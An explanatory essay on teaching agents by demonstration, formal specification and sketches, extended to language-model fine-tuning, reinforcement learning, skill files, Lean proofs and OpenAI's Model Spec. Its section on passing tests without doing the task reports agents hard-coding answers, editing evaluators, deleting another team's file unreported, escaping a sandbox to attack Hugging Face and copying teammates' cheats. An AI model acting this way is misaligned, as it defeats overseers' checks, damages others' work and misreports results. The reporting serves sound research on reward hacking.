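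Because a state records only which subgoals are complete, the automaton can accept orders that nobody demonstrated. Suppose one recording places blocks in the order A, B, C, D and another in the order B, A, D, C. Both pass through the state where A and B are in place, so the automaton also accepts A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. This is useful if the order of one pair doesn't depend on the order of the other, but wrong if the second pair has to follow the same pattern as the first, as with the agent that must pass both rocks on the same side. The method also counts each subgoal only once per run, so it can't represent a patrol, and it has no subgoal for "stay dry".

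### Reading and editing what the machine inferred

A person can edit an automaton by hand, unlike the weights of a cloned policy. In *Learning to Plan with Logical Automata*, Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019) trained a network on demonstrations of packing a sandwich or a burger, and then a banana, into a lunchbox. The network learned a table that gives the next automaton state for each state and event, which it uses to plan its movements.

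Araki and colleagues made a robot pack only sandwiches by editing its transition table so that picking up the burger no longer counted as progress. They made it pack the banana first by swapping the events that lead out of two states. Without retraining, the edited network packed the banana first in 95% of 1,000 simulated runs, compared with 89.8% for a network trained on the new order from the start. A real arm succeeded in 75 of 80 trials across the original task and three edited versions, and four of the five failures came from dropping the banana.

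The edit works only if the planner uses the table. Araki and colleagues also trained a network that learned a similar table but planned without it. This network completed the original task in 71.9% of runs, compared with 83.2% for the network that planned with its table. After the same edit, it packed the banana first in only 1.1% of runs, so editing a readable summary of a policy may not give a person control over it, even if the summary is accurate.

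Editing the learned table can also correct bad habits picked up from the demonstrations. In a simulated driving world, the table gave a 10% chance of ignoring a red light, and the car ran 9.88% of red lights. With that entry changed to 0, the car ran no red lights.

A 10% chance of ignoring a red light is easy to spot, but other mistakes are much harder to see. People who checked formal specifications in Siu and colleagues' experiment judged fewer than half of them correctly. An inferred rule is no easier to check than a written one, and it may be harder because the person whose intention it should capture didn't choose its parts.

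Bad examples can help a learned rule capture the differences that matter. In *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025) start with strategies labeled good or bad and search for the shortest formula that holds for all the good ones and none of the bad. In an office world, the formula could require the agent to deliver coffee and avoid a decoration, each with a probability of at least 90%. They also limit how deeply the formula can nest its temporal operators, partly to keep it readable. But if every bad strategy fails to deliver the coffee, the shortest formula doesn't need to mention the decoration.

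The same gap appears in Araki and colleagues' tables. In one task, the agent had to collect four keys in a fixed order to open four doors. The full automaton had 33 states, but the demonstrations visited only six. The network learned the order of the keys correctly, and every unexpected entry in its table concerned an event that had never occurred in that state during training. The researchers shaded these entries grey in the published table because they otherwise look just like the ones learned from evidence. A person who edits a learned rule needs the same marking to see which entries have no evidence behind them.

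## How do the three choices appear in language models?

A language model has a policy too. The state is the text so far, each action adds a *token* (a word or piece of a word), and a finished answer is a trajectory. Developers first train the model to predict huge amounts of ordinary text. They then get it to do particular jobs, using methods that have a lot in common with demonstrations, formal specifications and sketches.

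### Worked answers, tests and skill files

*Supervised fine-tuning* is the counterpart of demonstration. Someone collects questions $x$ with good answers $y$, and training adjusts the model's policy $\pi$ to reduce

$$-\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

This is the log loss from behaviour cloning, summed over tokens instead of game actions. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes the two methods as closely related. But an agent that clones the stick recording learns only from those six rows, whereas a pretrained model can often partly solve a problem before it is trained on any worked answers. A question usually has many good answers, too. If the worked answer ends "so the total is 24", training lowers the probability of "which gives 24" along with that of every wrong ending.

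For language models, the counterpart of direct specification is a reward based on checking the model's answers. A program or grader scores each answer, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A proof checker is exact because it accepts only proofs in which every step follows from fixed rules. Software tests are also exact, but only for the inputs they try. A *rubric* is much looser because it lists criteria such as "explains the main risk clearly", and the grader, often another language model, has to decide what "clearly" means.

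Most of these checks cover only the finished answer, while a temporal-logic formula covers the whole run. A test of a finished program therefore can't include a rule like "never enter the water", which depends on what the agent did along the way.

Plans, subgoal lists and *skill files* (documents that an agent reads before doing a certain kind of job) resemble policy sketches. Unlike the crafting agent, a pretrained model can already interpret a name such as "export the table", so it can often follow a new list without further training. Skill files can also contain explanations, prohibitions and examples, which sketches cannot.

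### Fine-tuning compared with checkable rewards

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared worked answers and checkable rewards using the same model and equal amounts of computation. In one task, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt gave the new values. In the other task, it followed directions through city streets. It trained on compass directions, such as "northeast", and was tested on relative ones, such as "slightly right".

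Both versions started from the same fine-tuned model. One then trained on more worked answers, while the other practised with a program that checked its answers and let it try again. The table shows the percentage of card games solved and the percentage of correct navigation steps, both under the changed rules.

| Task | Starting model | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
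| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Reinforcement learning helped only a little with the cards, but further fine-tuning made the model worse at everything. Reinforcement learning still needed some fine-tuning first. When Chu and colleagues applied it directly to the base model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling answers that earned no reward. The crafting agent that never made its first stick had much the same problem. Reinforcement learning also couldn't rescue a model that had been fine-tuned too much.

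Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, blamed the training prompts. If the instructions are identical in every example, the model can ignore them and still predict every answer. They tested this with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. A model fine-tuned on the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right" solved no puzzles when the prompt renamed the moves 1 to 4. When the researchers kept the renamed prompt but scored the answers by the old names, the model solved 93% of the puzzles, which showed that it could still play but was ignoring the new names.

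The fix was to name the moves with four random words in each training example and explain them in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of puzzles a Qwen model solved after different kinds of training. "Reasoning" means the worked answers included the thinking behind each move.

| Training | Original names | Numbers as names | Two boxes | Two boxes, larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 98 | 0 | 35 | 19 |
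| Moves only, varied names | 91 | 89 | 33 | 9 |
| Reasoning, varied names | 100 | 98 | 58 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 69 | 36 | 10 |

Varying the names solved the naming problem but didn't help with harder puzzles, which also required the reasoning. With both, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on nearly every test. The main exception was a card game with five cards, where a Llama model solved 23% after fine-tuning and 37% after reinforcement learning.

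Two features of the experiments weaken this defence of imitation. Lin and colleagues took the worked reasoning from another model, which they had first trained on the same tasks by reinforcement learning, so the fine-tuned models were copying what reinforcement learning had found. In Sokoban, the reinforcement learner was rewarded for choosing the same move as an expert, even though another move might also have solved the puzzle, so the Sokoban results don't compare imitation with a reward for success.

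A second reply concerns the length of training. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned models on about 20,000 maths problems with long worked reasoning and correct final answers. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was much better at maths but had improved little in some other subjects and got worse in others, as earlier studies had found. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% in programming and from 44.1% to 63.3% in graduate-level science.

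Training on reasoning about a simple number game also raised the model's score on a maths competition, from 14.7% to 41.7%, while training on maths solutions without the reasoning raised it only to 17.0%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model picked up general habits such as checking its work and backtracking. But training on long reasoning also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after writing a justification such as "for educational purposes".

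The claim that "SFT memorizes" is therefore too broad. Supervised fine-tuning can generalise if a capable model trains for long enough on examples that vary enough and include good reasoning. The two methods may still change a model in different ways. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that fine-tuning quickly adds specialised internal features, whereas reinforcement learning largely preserves the existing ones. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning trains the model on text it wrote itself, much as DAgger trains an agent on states it reached itself. *Capsule Lens* (September 2026) still described the findings as seemingly contradictory.

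### Demonstrations divided into named subgoals

A person can also demonstrate a task to a language model without training it, by putting a recording in the prompt. Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026), in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, tested different ways of writing these recordings. Claude Sonnet 4 had to edit presentations in Google Slides, with or without a recording of the actions needed. A *flat log* listed every click and keystroke in order. The grouped version listed the same actions under named subgoals, such as "Open text box tool". A program divided the actions into groups using fixed rules, such as starting a new group when the user switched from navigating to typing.

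The model tried each task three times, and a task counted as solved if at least two attempts worked. On 43 vaguely worded tasks, such as "make this slide look more professional", it solved

- 76.7% (33 tasks) without a recording,
- 86.0% (37 tasks) with a flat log, and
- 90.7% (39 tasks) with named subgoals.

On 42 precisely worded tasks, recordings made no significant difference to the success rate, which stayed between 85.7% and 88.1% in every format. A demonstration adds little if the description already contains everything the model needs.

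Only the difference between named subgoals and no recording was statistically significant. The results for individual tasks also suggest a narrower conclusion than the paper's subtitle, *Hierarchical Structure Beats Flat Action Logs*. Both kinds of recording helped with the same six tasks. Their results differed on only two others, which the model had solved every time without a recording. The flat log made the model fail these tasks, and grouping the actions prevented most of that harm. One of them required making a title and subtitle consistent, and the flat log led the model to confuse the steps for one with the steps for the other.

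The experiment covered one model and one application. It didn't test sketches on their own, because every grouped recording still contained all the actions, and it didn't separate the effect of the names from that of the boundaries. Adding preconditions, expected results and marked parameters made no measurable difference.

Skill files are closer to a policy sketch because they can describe a procedure without a recording of it. Xing and colleagues cite a benchmark in which carefully edited, modular files improved agents' performance by 16.2 percentage points, while long, unstructured ones made it worse.

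### What imitation copies, and where it runs out

A fine-tuned model picks up its demonstrator's faults, as a robot trained by behavioural cloning does. When Ren and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on low-quality maths solutions, its programming score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%, and even its score on a standard maths test fell slightly. A model can also copy the wrong part of a good example. Weaker models given long worked reasoning tended to write longer answers without reasoning much better. In two of the precise slide tasks, the recording contained coordinates or colours that didn't suit the task. The model had succeeded at both tasks without a recording, but failed with every kind of recording.

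Even perfect demonstrations give no direct guidance beyond what the demonstrator can do. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has discussed this limit for *apprenticeship learning*, in which an expert defines a goal by demonstrating how to achieve it. With most approaches to controlling AI, people worry that a system will stop behaving as intended as it becomes more capable. Christiano argues that with apprenticeship learning, the difficulty is getting the best performance out of a more capable system. In the cautious version of apprenticeship learning, the machine can do a task only if a person can already do it in much the same way.

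Christiano suggests getting past this limit by imitating a person who has AI assistants. A mathematician with assistants might write proofs they couldn't write alone. New assistants could learn from those proofs and help with harder ones, and the process could repeat. Christiano points out that in some fields this would amount to ordinary reinforcement learning with an unnecessary person in the loop, so a convincing demonstration would need the person to contribute something useful.

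Christiano also suggests demonstrating each step together with the reason for it. The gains from worked reasoning in Lin and colleagues' experiment fit this idea. Their demonstrator was a model improved by reinforcement learning, so the demonstrations were limited by that model's ability rather than a person's.

### Passing the test without doing the task

A reward can favour an answer that nobody knew how to demonstrate, but it can also favour cheating. Suppose a model has to write a program that finds the shortest route on any map, and the tests use only three maps. The model could write a program that recognises those maps and prints the correct answers. That program would pass every test but wouldn't work on any other map.

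In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The estimates are imprecise (the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences between the best models mean little, but the gap between the best and the worst is far too large to be sampling error.

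Gray Swan's cases include more than tampering with tests. In one, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion. The agent freed up the space, but the instruction had no constraint like "never enter the water" to protect files in use.

Agents can put a lot of effort into cheating. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer.

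*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or altering the function that evaluates the result. Closing these loopholes with simple changes to the environment reduced cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed as many tasks as before. But models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder ones, perhaps because they couldn't find an honest solution.

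A looser check can also catch cheating that an exact one misses. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming tasks where they could easily hard-code answers or edit the tests. A language model judge detected clear cases of cheating very well, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

Telling the agent not to cheat is less reliable. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that agents sometimes ignore such instructions even while mentioning them in their reasoning.

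Agents also learn to cheat from one another's examples. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six models. When agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough and had no earlier work to look at, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", although a learner trying to infer the rule could have used that label to rule out the cheat.

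### When the test is a proof checker

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed, shows what an exact test can achieve. Nobody could have demonstrated a proof, because nobody had one until AI produced one in November 2026. At the time, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) as a claimed proof, made with Claude in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

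A Lean proof consists of a statement and an argument for it, both in a formal language. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and the rules of logic. Hard-coding answers for a few test cases doesn't work, because the argument has to cover every case in the statement. Barring a bug in the kernel, any argument that passes proves the statement.

People still have to make sure that it's the right statement. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function $\zeta$, which takes a complex number $s$. It says that

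$$\text{if }\zeta(s)=0\text{ and }0<\operatorname{Re}(s)<1,\text{ then }\operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

where $\operatorname{Re}(s)$ is the real part of $s$. Suppose someone mistakenly writes $\operatorname{Re}(s)>1$ as the condition. The zeta function is never zero there, so the new statement has no cases to cover and is true for a trivial reason. Lean would accept a short proof of it, and the Riemann hypothesis would be no closer to a solution. A mistake in the definition of $\zeta$ could do similar damage. Someone also has to check that the proof doesn't add an axiom that assumes the result, although Lean can list the axioms a proof uses.

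Checking all this is much less work than checking the whole proof. For a famous conjecture, mathematicians also already agree on what the statement should be, whereas a robot's owner has no agreed specification to compare with.

### A specification in prose

Much of what people want from an assistant can't be written in a form that a proof checker or test could verify. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, is a direct specification in ordinary language. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the October 2026 version, explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

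The document combines this judgement with firm safety boundaries, which play the same role as "never enter the water". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both sets of limits. A chain of command determines which instructions apply when they conflict. Within the boundaries, the model is supposed to apply five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The update also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style.

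The agent that deleted another team's file shows why values might help where a list of rules is not enough. A rule against deleting files would have made the job impossible, and nobody had written the narrower rule the agent needed. An agent that considered what the user wanted and who else might be affected would have had a reason to ask before deleting the file.

A rule written in prose doesn't have the exact meaning of a formula. There is no detector for whether a consequence was "foreseeable" or whether the model showed enough "care". The model has to interpret the rule as well as follow it, and two careful readers may disagree about whether it succeeded.

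Writing the document doesn't make a model follow it, either. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Reuters, says that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the new version of the Model Spec and that the company is exploring new ways to train them on the spec's principles.

The Model Spec also includes examples, which could show how its principles apply, as the lists in Littman's dishwasher manual did for its rules. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), objects that the answers to many of the new examples are too obvious to show what to do in difficult cases. An example can't show which reading of a principle OpenAI intended if every reasonable reading leads to the same answer. Similarly, a demonstration that avoids water can't reveal a rule about water if the dry route was the shortest anyway.
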